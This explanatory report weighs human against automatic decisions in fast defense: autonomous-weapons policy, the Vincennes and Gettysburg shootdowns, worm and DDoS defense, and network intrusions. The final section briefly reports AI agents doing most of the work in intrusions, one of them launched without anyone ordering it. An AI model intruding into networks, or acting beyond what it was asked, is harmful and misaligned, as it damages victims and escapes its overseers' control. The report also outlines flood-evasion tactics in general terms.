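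US officials are trying to get anti-drone weapons to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set a 10-day target for legal reviews in a memo signed on September 28, 2026, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. The memo speeds up the paperwork before a weapon arrives but doesn't change the rules for using it. A corrected version came out in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

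### What US policy requires

The main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left this phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

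The directive sorts weapons into three groups that roughly match having a person in, on or out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets but lets a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human action once someone has activated it.

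The directive allows all three. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the earlier version of the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 revision kept that approach. It requires most autonomous weapons to pass a review by three senior officials before formal development and another before the military puts them into service.

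Phalanx and Trophy fit one of the exemptions from the senior review. It covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed vehicle, ship or base against "time-critical or saturation attacks," provided they target objects, not people. A rocket fired from 100 meters is a time-critical attack, and 20 drones at once could be a saturation attack. These weapons must still pass the usual tests and legal checks.

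An operator can shut down a Phalanx after a wrong burst and so limit the damage, which may be enough for the weapon to count as "supervised". But the operator often has too little time to stop the first burst, and with Trophy at close range there is never enough time.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for not covering the CIA, which has used armed drones, and called for transparent reviews and few waivers. The directive also excludes cyber weapons.

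In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. It also calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. The update was due in early September, but none had been reported by late November. Congress has also taken up the subject, as the Arms Control Association reported in July in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

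Just Security recommends that the update define "specific target group" more tightly. An officer might send a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, only for the tanks to scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets. A Phalanx rarely raises this problem, because it protects one ship and fires only at what approaches.

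### The UN talks

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026.

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Before the meeting, the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book.

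The conference agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. Any of the 128 parties can veto a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, and that campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

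Supporters of a treaty worry mainly about weapons that attack people. A legal adviser to the Red Cross told WGCU that such a weapon might not recognize that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, although the laws of war forbid attacking either. The person who activates it may also not know what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. These objections apply much less to a gun that shoots at missiles approaching a ship at sea, although one such gun did shoot down the Intruder with its crew aboard.

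Campaigners' definition of autonomous weapons nevertheless covers such guns. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. The organizations wanted a year of negotiations on a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

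The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. Phalanx and Trophy target objects, so whether they would be banned depends on what counts as meaningful control. If a person must be able to stop each shot, Trophy would be banned. If a person only has to choose where, when and against what the weapon may fire, both could be allowed, and regulation would then cover how narrow those choices must be and who may make them.

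Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, so that no single country can block a treaty. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s. The United States never ratified the resulting treaty, but it gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU.

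## Shootdowns decided by people: Vincennes, Gettysburg and Kuwait

Requiring a person to approve each shot prevents mistakes only if that person notices them. In 1988 and 2024, two US Navy cruisers fired on aircraft that posed no threat. Both ships had the Aegis system, which can fire automatically, but in each case the captain decided to fire. The captain in 1988 had more than three and a half minutes to think, nearly 15 times as long as a Patriot crew has to veto a shot. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters, though it is less clear who decided to fire.

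### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments on them. Fogarty could follow events almost to the second because the ship's Aegis system recorded its radar data and the buttons its operators pressed.

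Iran and Iraq were still at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. After the attack on USS Stark the year before, the Navy had reminded its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at first. There had been intelligence warnings of an Iranian attack around the July 4 weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian planes shared. When the airliner took off, Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes.

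The table counts from the moment the ship's radar picked up the airliner. Distances are in nautical miles, of 1.85 km each.

| Time after detection | Distance | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 900 ft | Radar detects the airliner |
| 3–4 min | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a radio code used by Iranian F-14s |
| 4–5 min | 28 | About 7,000 ft | Captain Will Rogers tells his superiors he will fire at 20 miles |
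| 5–6 min | 20 | About 10,000 ft | Rogers decides to wait |
| 6–7 min | 15 | 11,000 ft | Rogers begins to hear that the plane is descending |
| 7 min 5 s | About 12 | About 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 7 min 43 s | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first of two missiles hits |

Rogers' superiors agreed to his plan on condition that he warn the plane first. They had no time to check the plane's identity, so this second approval relied entirely on what Vincennes had told them. The ship sent repeated warnings by radio. The airliner's pilots were busy with the takeoff and climb, and Fogarty thought they were probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

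Fogarty estimated that Rogers learned of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, put the interval at about four minutes but thought Rogers really made the decision in less than one, as the plane came within ten miles. Rogers spent much of the interval dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and Vincennes turned so hard to aim the other that equipment fell over in the control room.

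### A climb that the crew reported as a descent

The recorded data show the airliner climbing from takeoff until the missiles hit. But in the 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, he heard that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking fighter might.

The main source of these reports was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own console displayed the correct altitude. He feared that the officers would forget the plane during the gun battle, so he repeated his warning at every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers' adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking them, though Crist points out that a quick look at the console in front of him would have shown the plane climbing. The adviser told the inquiry that he knew these operators to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them.

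Others in the room also remembered a descent. One operator recalled the plane at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away, but Aegis had recorded 8,400 feet at the first distance and 12,950 at the second. Several people recalled 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these recollections to half a minute after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

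Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the difference. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The conviction had probably begun with the F-14 code. To read an aircraft's radio code, an operator had to set the equipment to the aircraft's distance and keep adjusting it by hand as the aircraft moved. This operator left it set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds, so the code probably came from a military plane on the ground. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation for the altitude. The coordinator may have read out the distance, which really was falling, and he or his listeners mistook it for the altitude.

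The displays made such a mistake easier. The officers' large shared screens did not show altitude. The consoles gave it as a number, so an operator had to remember the previous reading to tell a climb from a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives a rival explanation, based on the numbers Aegis assigns to aircraft. Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides was using. The number 4474 soon reappeared on the network, attached to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. In this account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

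An airport's history page is a weak source, and Fogarty's log does not mention the question. But the log does show that someone on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, between one and two minutes before the decision, when that jet was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later gave the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, although it was about 380. Fogarty ruled out a confusion of tracks because the number 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once, but someone could still have used the old number. The match in speed makes the theory hard to dismiss, though the theory cannot explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent while his console showed a climb.

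Crist thought the last, false report that the plane was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because a plane at the true altitude could still have attacked and the crew would still have classed it as "unidentified assumed hostile". Standing instructions required ships to presume that every aircraft coming from Iran was an enemy, and Crist ordered those instructions corrected.

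### What the captain's judgment added

Rogers's adviser urged him to fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the ship had detected none of the radar signals a fighter might give off. The airliner flew on for more than a minute. A machine with a fixed instruction to fire at 20 miles would have shot it down sooner.

The extra minute did not help, because nobody used it to check the altitude. Other checks had also failed. When the plane first appeared, an operator looked through the timetable of commercial flights, but Flight 655 was running 27 minutes late. An officer later jumped up and said the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

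The first missile left the ship 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key. Operators were still completing the commands that Aegis needed, and one had pressed the same button more than 20 times while the step still needed an officer's authorization. There was ample time to veto the launch, but no one tried, because the key people believed they were firing at a fighter.

About 18 miles away, the captain of Sides saw the same plane on his own ship's equipment. Two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. He noted its altitude as 11,000 feet and considered the lack of radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He judged the plane harmless and turned his attention to another aircraft. He had no more time than Rogers did, but he was not fighting gunboats and the plane was not heading toward him.

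Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information Aegis generated. He still found that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had heard, that nobody had been negligent, and that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly low over a battle. U.S. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew an administrative censure. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the General Accounting Office, which audits U.S. government spending, criticized the Navy's operational tests of Aegis for lacking stress training that might have prepared its operators for such a moment.

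### Gettysburg and the fighters coming home

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy Super Hornet fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many passages redacted. Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* both reconstruct the night from it.

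The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected. Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defense, but it had rejoined the carrier only days before and had spent 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. Its crew took no part in planning the attack. When commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend against drones, Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to object.

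Equipment faults left the crew with poor information about nearby aircraft. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment, which should have identified the jets as friendly, was not working properly, and the people on watch did not know. Gettysburg had limited its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was also having trouble. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They marked the two approaching jets as unknown, and the crew then mistook the first for a cruise missile.

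The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The first jet's crew thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers picked them up. The second jet was about a minute behind, and its crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The Washington Times (2025) writes that this missile deactivated before impact, but does not explain why. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third fighter but did not fire on it.

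At 11:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on something the group had been treating as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the group's watch ordered anyone to hold fire. On the cruiser, people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Those five minutes show how slowly a correction can travel once someone has noticed an error. They came after the first report of trouble, so they do not show how long Hodges had to decide, and neither account gives that figure. The two shots were no more than about a minute apart, and a message that reached the cruiser within a few seconds might have prevented the second. Most of the delay was the time people took to realize what had happened and tell someone who could act, and a neural link would not have shortened that time.

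The investigators held Hodges responsible. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*). He had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning that crew members did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. He had completed a standard two-year tour, according to The Washington Times, and it is unclear from the released text whether the Navy removed him as a punishment.

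Unlike Rogers, Hodges could not have corrected the mistake by trusting the system, because the system had marked the jets wrongly. He needed information from the people who knew the jets were friendly, either in the cockpits or on the carrier where both were about to land. The IFF fault also affected other ships. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

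### Three American fighters over Kuwait

The United States began a 40-day air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. Early on March 2, Kuwaiti time, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation (Schogol, *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident*). Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and its army said its air defense force had confronted "hostile aerial targets" at dawn, without saying how many or what they were (Fox News, *3 US warplanes shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*, 2026).

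"Air defenses" suggests missile batteries on the ground, but the US Congressional Research Service later listed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter as the shooter (Scanlon, 2026, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*). The service compiled its list from news accounts and official statements, without access to classified assessments, and warned that its attributions might change. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) still cited the service's data in late September. Central Command does not appear to have published a finding on the cause.

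If a fighter pilot fired, a person chose to attack three friendly aircraft and continued after the first mistake. If a ground battery fired, an operator may or may not have approved the shots. Until investigators publish what the shooter saw and how much time there was, it will be unclear whether human judgment failed or what might have helped it.

The Army has released more about an attack in Kuwait the day before, in which an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026) reports that neither radar nor any other defense detected the drone, and no alarm sounded. Soldiers returning from their bunkers after an all-clear heard an unusual sound for about 10 seconds before the drone struck. A defender could have done a great deal in 10 seconds, but there was no target to approve or reject because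 nothing had detected the drone.

### Would a machine have decided better?

Fogarty's remark about Aegis does not show that an automatic system would have spared Flight 655, because the outcome would have depended on the system's firing rule. A rule to fire at any unidentified plane that approached and ignored warnings would have destroyed the airliner. Adding a requirement that the plane be descending would have spared it, but would also have let through a real attacker that stayed high. Crowe noted that no one had ever claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment.

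Automatic fire would probably have been no better on Gettysburg. A program using the same faulty tracks would probably have attacked both jets, and perhaps the third as well.

These cases also make human judgment look worse than it is, because inquiries follow disasters and rarely examine decisions not to fire. While Vincennes was tracking the airliner, its crew challenged an Iranian military patrol plane 64 miles to the west. The plane's crew replied that they were on a search mission and would stay away. The Vincennes crew suspected that the plane might be helping an attacker find the ship, but they did not shoot at it.

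## Worms and traffic floods: network defense in seconds

The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg had to judge one or two aircraft, but network defenders can face thousands of attacking machines, and the number may grow while they decide. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file, turns each victim into another attacker. Traffic floods don't spread this way, but they can knock a website offline and end before a technician reads the first alert.

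### How a worm grows

A worm exploits a flaw that many computers share. Each infected machine sends messages called probes to other internet addresses, often at random. When a probe reaches a machine with the flaw, that machine becomes infected and starts probing too.

Suppose N machines have the flaw and each infected machine sends r probes a second. The internet's main addressing scheme has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion, so the number of vulnerable machines that each infected machine reaches per second is

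β = r × N / 2³²

If i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, it grows at the rate

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

At first i is tiny, so almost every vulnerable machine that a probe reaches is still uninfected, and infections double at regular intervals. Later, more probes reach machines that are already infected, and growth slows.

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, appeared at about 12:30 a.m. New York time on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth from probes that reached networks they were monitoring. The best record came from the University of Wisconsin, where everything sent to a block of unused addresses was logged.

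The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It carried no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic clogged networks and led to canceled flights and cash machine failures.

The formula gives nearly the same speed. Each infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second on average, and about one address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so each infected machine found a victim roughly every 14 seconds. Because the victims started probing immediately, the number of infected machines should have doubled about every 10 seconds.

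Slammer spread fast because it fit into a single packet, the small unit in which data travel, and an infected machine could send the next packet without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for a reply from each machine it contacted, and the number of machines it infected doubled about every 37 minutes.

At Slammer's initial rate, one infected machine becomes 4 after 17 seconds, 16 after 34 seconds and 64 after 51 seconds. After a minute there are about 130, and after two minutes nearly 18,000. In practice, growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's traffic had filled many of the connections it needed.

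If network engineers had noticed the Slammer worm immediately, joined a conference call and agreed ten minutes later to block it, more than 90 percent of the machines they wanted to protect would already have been infected. Many sites did begin to filter Slammer's traffic within an hour, which eased the load on the networks. But Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

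Faster human reactions would have done little to limit the Slammer worm. If one button could have stopped it everywhere, infections would have grown by less than 5 percent during a person's choice reaction time of 550 ms. A neural link that cut that time by 100 ms would have reduced the final number of infections by less than 1 percent.

People did have time to protect their machines before the attack. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier.

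### How soon a quarantine must begin

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that attackers could take over vast numbers of machines. They thought a well-designed worm might reach most of its targets in less than 15 minutes. Bradner (2003) pointed out that Slammer had spread even faster than that, and that it would be hard for automatic defenses to react in time.

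In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues calculated how fast such defenses would have to be. They simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine sending 10 probes a second, and compared two ways of containing it. An *address blacklist* blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. A *content filter* blocks any packet that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it.

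The team first assumed that every network took part. It counted the worm as contained if no more than 1 percent of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours in at least 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks. To meet that standard, a blacklist had to react within 20 minutes and a content filter within two hours.

A blacklist has less time to work than a content filter because it must identify every infected machine separately. At 10 probes a second, an infected machine needs about 20 minutes on average to find a victim. If blocking it takes longer than that, the typical infected machine will have infected another one first. By the same calculation, a blacklist would have had to block each machine infected by Slammer within about 14 seconds. A content filter needs to recognize the worm only once, although a worm that changes its code with each copy can evade the filter.

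Faster worms leave less time for blacklisting or content filtering. At 100 probes a second, limiting infections to 10 percent requires a blacklist to react within 3 minutes and a content filter within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even a content filter must react within 2 minutes. Slammer sent more probes but had fewer vulnerable machines to find, so in this model it is equivalent to a worm sending about 830 probes a second. Content filters everywhere would have had to start working little more than two minutes after its release.

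Not every network would use filters, however. In simulations of Code Red with a two-hour reaction time, the worm infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines even when content filters protected the customers of 75 percent of networks. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5 percent, because much of the traffic between other networks passes through those providers.

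Fast reactions could not make up for gaps in coverage. Against a worm sending 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, even if they reacted in less than a second. The filters missed only 0.3 to 1.1 percent of routes, depending on the counting method, but a fast worm found enough victims through those routes.

A filter can contain a worm automatically before anyone understands it, because it needs only a reliable way to recognize the worm's traffic. CME's five-second pause in the Flash Crash similarly needed only a rule about prices. A new security patch takes people days to write and test. During the Code Red outbreak, repairing most of the infected machines took sixteen days.

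Slammer would also have been unusually easy to filter, because it used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that few essential services needed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues note that if it had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

### Floods of traffic

A denial-of-service attack sends a website or network more traffic than it can handle, so real users cannot get through. In a distributed attack, or DDoS, the traffic comes from many machines at once. Attackers usually use a *botnet*, a collection of hijacked devices whose owners may not notice anything wrong.

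Attackers can also send traffic to a victim through uninvolved servers. They send a server a short request with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the server sends the victim a much longer reply. Some servers send hundreds of times as much data as they receive.

Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* describes a flood blocked by the company, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the web and is based in the United States. The flood lasted 35 seconds and reached 31.4 terabits per second (Tbps), enough to fill more than 31,000 one-gigabit connections. The Hacker News (2026) dates it to November 2025 and attributes it to Aisuru/Kimwolf, a botnet of one to four million devices, mostly Android televisions.

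*Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) describes an earlier record attack of 29.7 Tbps. According to CyberInsider, Cloudflare detected and stopped it in 69 seconds.

Cloudflare describes no larger attack in its reports on the first nine months of 2026, but very large ones remained common. It counted 935 attacks above 1 Tbps from January to June (Cloudflare, 2026) and another 251 from July to September (Cloudflare, 2026). The second report also found that 96 percent of all floods aimed at the network itself ended in under ten minutes. The company argues that people have no practical chance to intervene in an attack, whether it lasts half a minute or ten minutes.

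Cloudflare sells automatic protection, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It is right about the 35-second attack, in which an analyst would barely have had time to open the alert. But someone who blocks a ten-minute flood after five minutes halves the time under attack, whereas a veto that reaches a missile too late achieves nothing. Even so, a shop offline for five minutes has already lost sales, and Cloudflare points out that the aftereffects of a short flood can last for hours.

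Very short attacks are also less common than the records suggest. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) cites Netscout, another seller of network defenses, which found that only 3.1 percent of attacks in the first half of 2026 lasted a minute or less. Arelion (2026), which runs a large internet backbone and also sells protection, gives an average attack duration of 8.9 minutes.

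A few floods last long enough for several shifts of technicians to work on them. Cloudflare recorded one in August 2026 that lasted nearly 50 hours. Russia's communications regulator reported one in November that lasted more than 20 days, according to Interfax's *Специалисты РКН отразили в ноябре почти 3,5 тыс. DDoS-атак* (2026).

### How a filter decides what to drop

The easiest traffic to reject comes from machines that have attacked before. Yoachimik and Pacheco write that nearly 70 percent of attacks using web requests came from botnets Cloudflare already knew about. About another 20 percent came from programs posing as browsers, came from browsers running without a screen, or had other suspicious features. The rest included unusual requests and floods aimed at login pages.

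A filter has less information about floods aimed at the network itself, because it may see only the size, origin and destination of each packet. It can look for features that the packets share and block matching packets once their volume passes a threshold. The attackers behind the 29.7 Tbps flood tried to avoid this by varying their packets at random and sending them to about 15,000 ports a second.

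Attackers can also get around a threshold by *carpet bombing*, which spreads the flood over many neighboring addresses. Suppose a filter reacts when any one address receives more than 1 gigabit per second. An attacker who sends 0.3 gigabits per second to each of 256 addresses never triggers it, but the network containing those addresses receives about 77 gigabits per second. The hosting company OVHcloud reports that such attacks also make it harder to remove hostile traffic without affecting legitimate users.

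A traffic filter with a lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more customers. Suppose a ticket seller's website normally receives 2,000 requests a second and its filter starts blocking at 10,000. When a popular concert goes on sale, fans send 15,000 requests a second and the filter blocks some of them. The company could raise the threshold to 20,000, but then an attack of 18,000 requests a second would get through.

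Blacklists can lead to similar mistakes. If everyone at a university shares one public address and one student's laptop joins a botnet, blocking that address cuts off the whole campus.

### What people still do

People write the filtering rules, set the thresholds and investigate when customers complain that they cannot get through. They also decide whom to protect. Netscout found that internet providers acted against only 23 percent of the attacks they observed, often prioritizing equipment that many customers share.

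Human analysts could not approve each block. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million network floods from July to September 2026, or one every 440 ms on average. An analyst who needed 550 ms to accept or reject each one would fall further behind all day. A neural link that saved 100 ms would cut this to 450 ms, which is still slightly too slow, even without looking at any evidence.

Cloudflare's staff do not always know what the filters are doing. In early 2025 the company's systems blocked about 13.5 million attacks in an 18-day campaign, nearly half of them aimed at Cloudflare itself. Employees discovered the campaign only while preparing a quarterly report. Cloudflare presents this as proof of how well its defenses work, but employees who missed a campaign of that size might also have missed a gradual increase in wrongly blocked users.

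Adding a person does not always prevent a bad block. On March 3, 2013, a Cloudflare program that analyzes attacks reported an attack using packets more than 99,900 bytes long, although the company's network allowed no packet larger than 4,470 bytes. An engineer wrote a rule to drop such packets, and Cloudflare's system sent it to the company's routers automatically. No packet could match the rule, but it triggered a fault that made the routers run out of memory and crash. Cloudflare said the crash cut off about 785,000 websites for roughly an hour. The engineer could have caught the error by comparing the reported packet size with the network's limit, but accepted the program's output, as the Patriot crews had.

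People also fight floods by finding those responsible, which takes months. In 2026 police from 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 users of services that sell attacks, took down 53 web domains and arrested four people. Authorities also broke up four large botnets early in the year. Cloudflare suggests this may explain why attacks above 1 Tbps fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. The connection is uncertain because such attacks rose more than sixfold in the second quarter, after the botnets were broken up.

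### Striking back automatically

Blocking protects the target but leaves the attacker's machines running. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind. He said it would detect the start of a foreign attack and block it, and could also strike back without human involvement. The NSA declined to comment, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

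Snowden objected that attackers can route their traffic through other people's machines. He said someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital.

The attacks described above support him. Slammer's probes came from computers it had already infected, and Aisuru's floods come largely from household televisions. When attackers forge a return address, the packets that reach the target come from servers that are only responding to requests. Cloudflare found that most floods in late 2025 came from addresses belonging to cloud companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, which rent computers to anyone.

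Blocking has to begin within seconds to be useful, but once a block is in place, a counterattack is much less urgent. A mistaken block usually ends when someone removes the rule, while a counterattack that mistakenly hits a hospital's computers may do permanent damage. Requiring a person to approve each counterattack would help only if that person had time to trace the original attack to its source, which could take far longer than the attack itself.

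## Network intrusions by AI agents, and defenses that act alone

A traffic flood is obvious once it starts, but an intruder tries to look like an ordinary user. The defender has to find one hostile login among thousands of normal ones, and cutting off the wrong person stops their work. Security programs now make many of these decisions.

The intruder may also be an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools so that it can choose and carry out one step after another without a person directing it. Agents have done most of the work in at least two large intrusions since 2025, and in one of them nobody had ordered the attack.

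### From the first computer to the rest

An intruder usually starts by gaining access to one computer or account, for example because an employee typed a password into a fake login page or a company left a known flaw unrepaired. The intruder then explores the network, collects more passwords and uses them to log in to other machines. Security staff call this *lateral movement*, and it continues until the intruder reaches something valuable and copies it, encrypts it for ransom or leaves a way back in.

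Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. Until that move, defenders can end the intrusion by disconnecting one computer, but afterward they also have to find every other computer the intruder has reached.

The US security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65 percent faster than the year before, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

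CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and bases the figures on intrusions it observed. The average also excludes intruders whom defenders stopped before they reached a second machine. Many of those were probably slow, so the average may overstate how fast intruders move.

If an alarm sounds two minutes after a break-in, and an analyst gets to it ten minutes later and takes another twelve to check it and disconnect the machine, the response is complete after 24 minutes. That is five minutes before the average intruder reaches a second machine. But the fastest intruder took only 27 seconds to do so, before the alarm would have sounded, so automating the response would not have helped without faster detection.

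### Cutting off a machine or an account

Many companies install a monitoring program on every computer. It sends a central server a record of new programs, logins and connections, and the server compares them with known attacks and with the computer's usual activity.

Suppose an accountant's laptop starts searching for other machines at 3 a.m. and then tries an administrator's password on 40 of them. Either event might have an innocent explanation, but together they push the laptop's risk score past a preset threshold. The server then sends the laptop's monitoring program a command to block every connection except the one to the server. The intruder loses contact with the laptop, but an analyst can still examine it and lift the block.

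Isolating a laptop does little against an intruder who has stolen a password and can use it from anywhere. In that case the security program disables the account and cancels its open sessions. Canceling the sessions is necessary because a successful login gives the user a token, a temporary digital pass that saves typing the password again. An intruder who had copied the token might otherwise keep using the account until the token expired.

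An analyst can release a laptop or restore an account within minutes, so the owner loses little more than working time if the defense made a mistake. Replacing a key that other programs use is harder to undo, because each of those programs stops working until someone gives it the new key. Wiping a computer destroys any files without a backup, along with the evidence of what the intruder did.

The same command can also have very different effects depending on the machine. Isolating a server that sends test results to hospital wards may delay treatment, and lifting the block later does not undo that delay.

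### Contests between automatic systems

Isolation leaves the original flaw in place for the next intruder. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has held two contests to see whether machines could find and repair such flaws without people.

In the Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016, seven automatic systems competed in Las Vegas for more than eight hours. Each had to repair flaws in software it had never seen, and look for flaws that its opponents had not yet repaired. DARPA (2016) wanted repairs within seconds, a job that usually took people months. Over 96 rounds of about five minutes each, the systems wrote 421 replacement programs, according to eWeek.

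The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against some of the world's best human hackers and finished last. DARPA's program manager had expected it to have an advantage in the first few minutes but had said that any finish above last place would be shocking.

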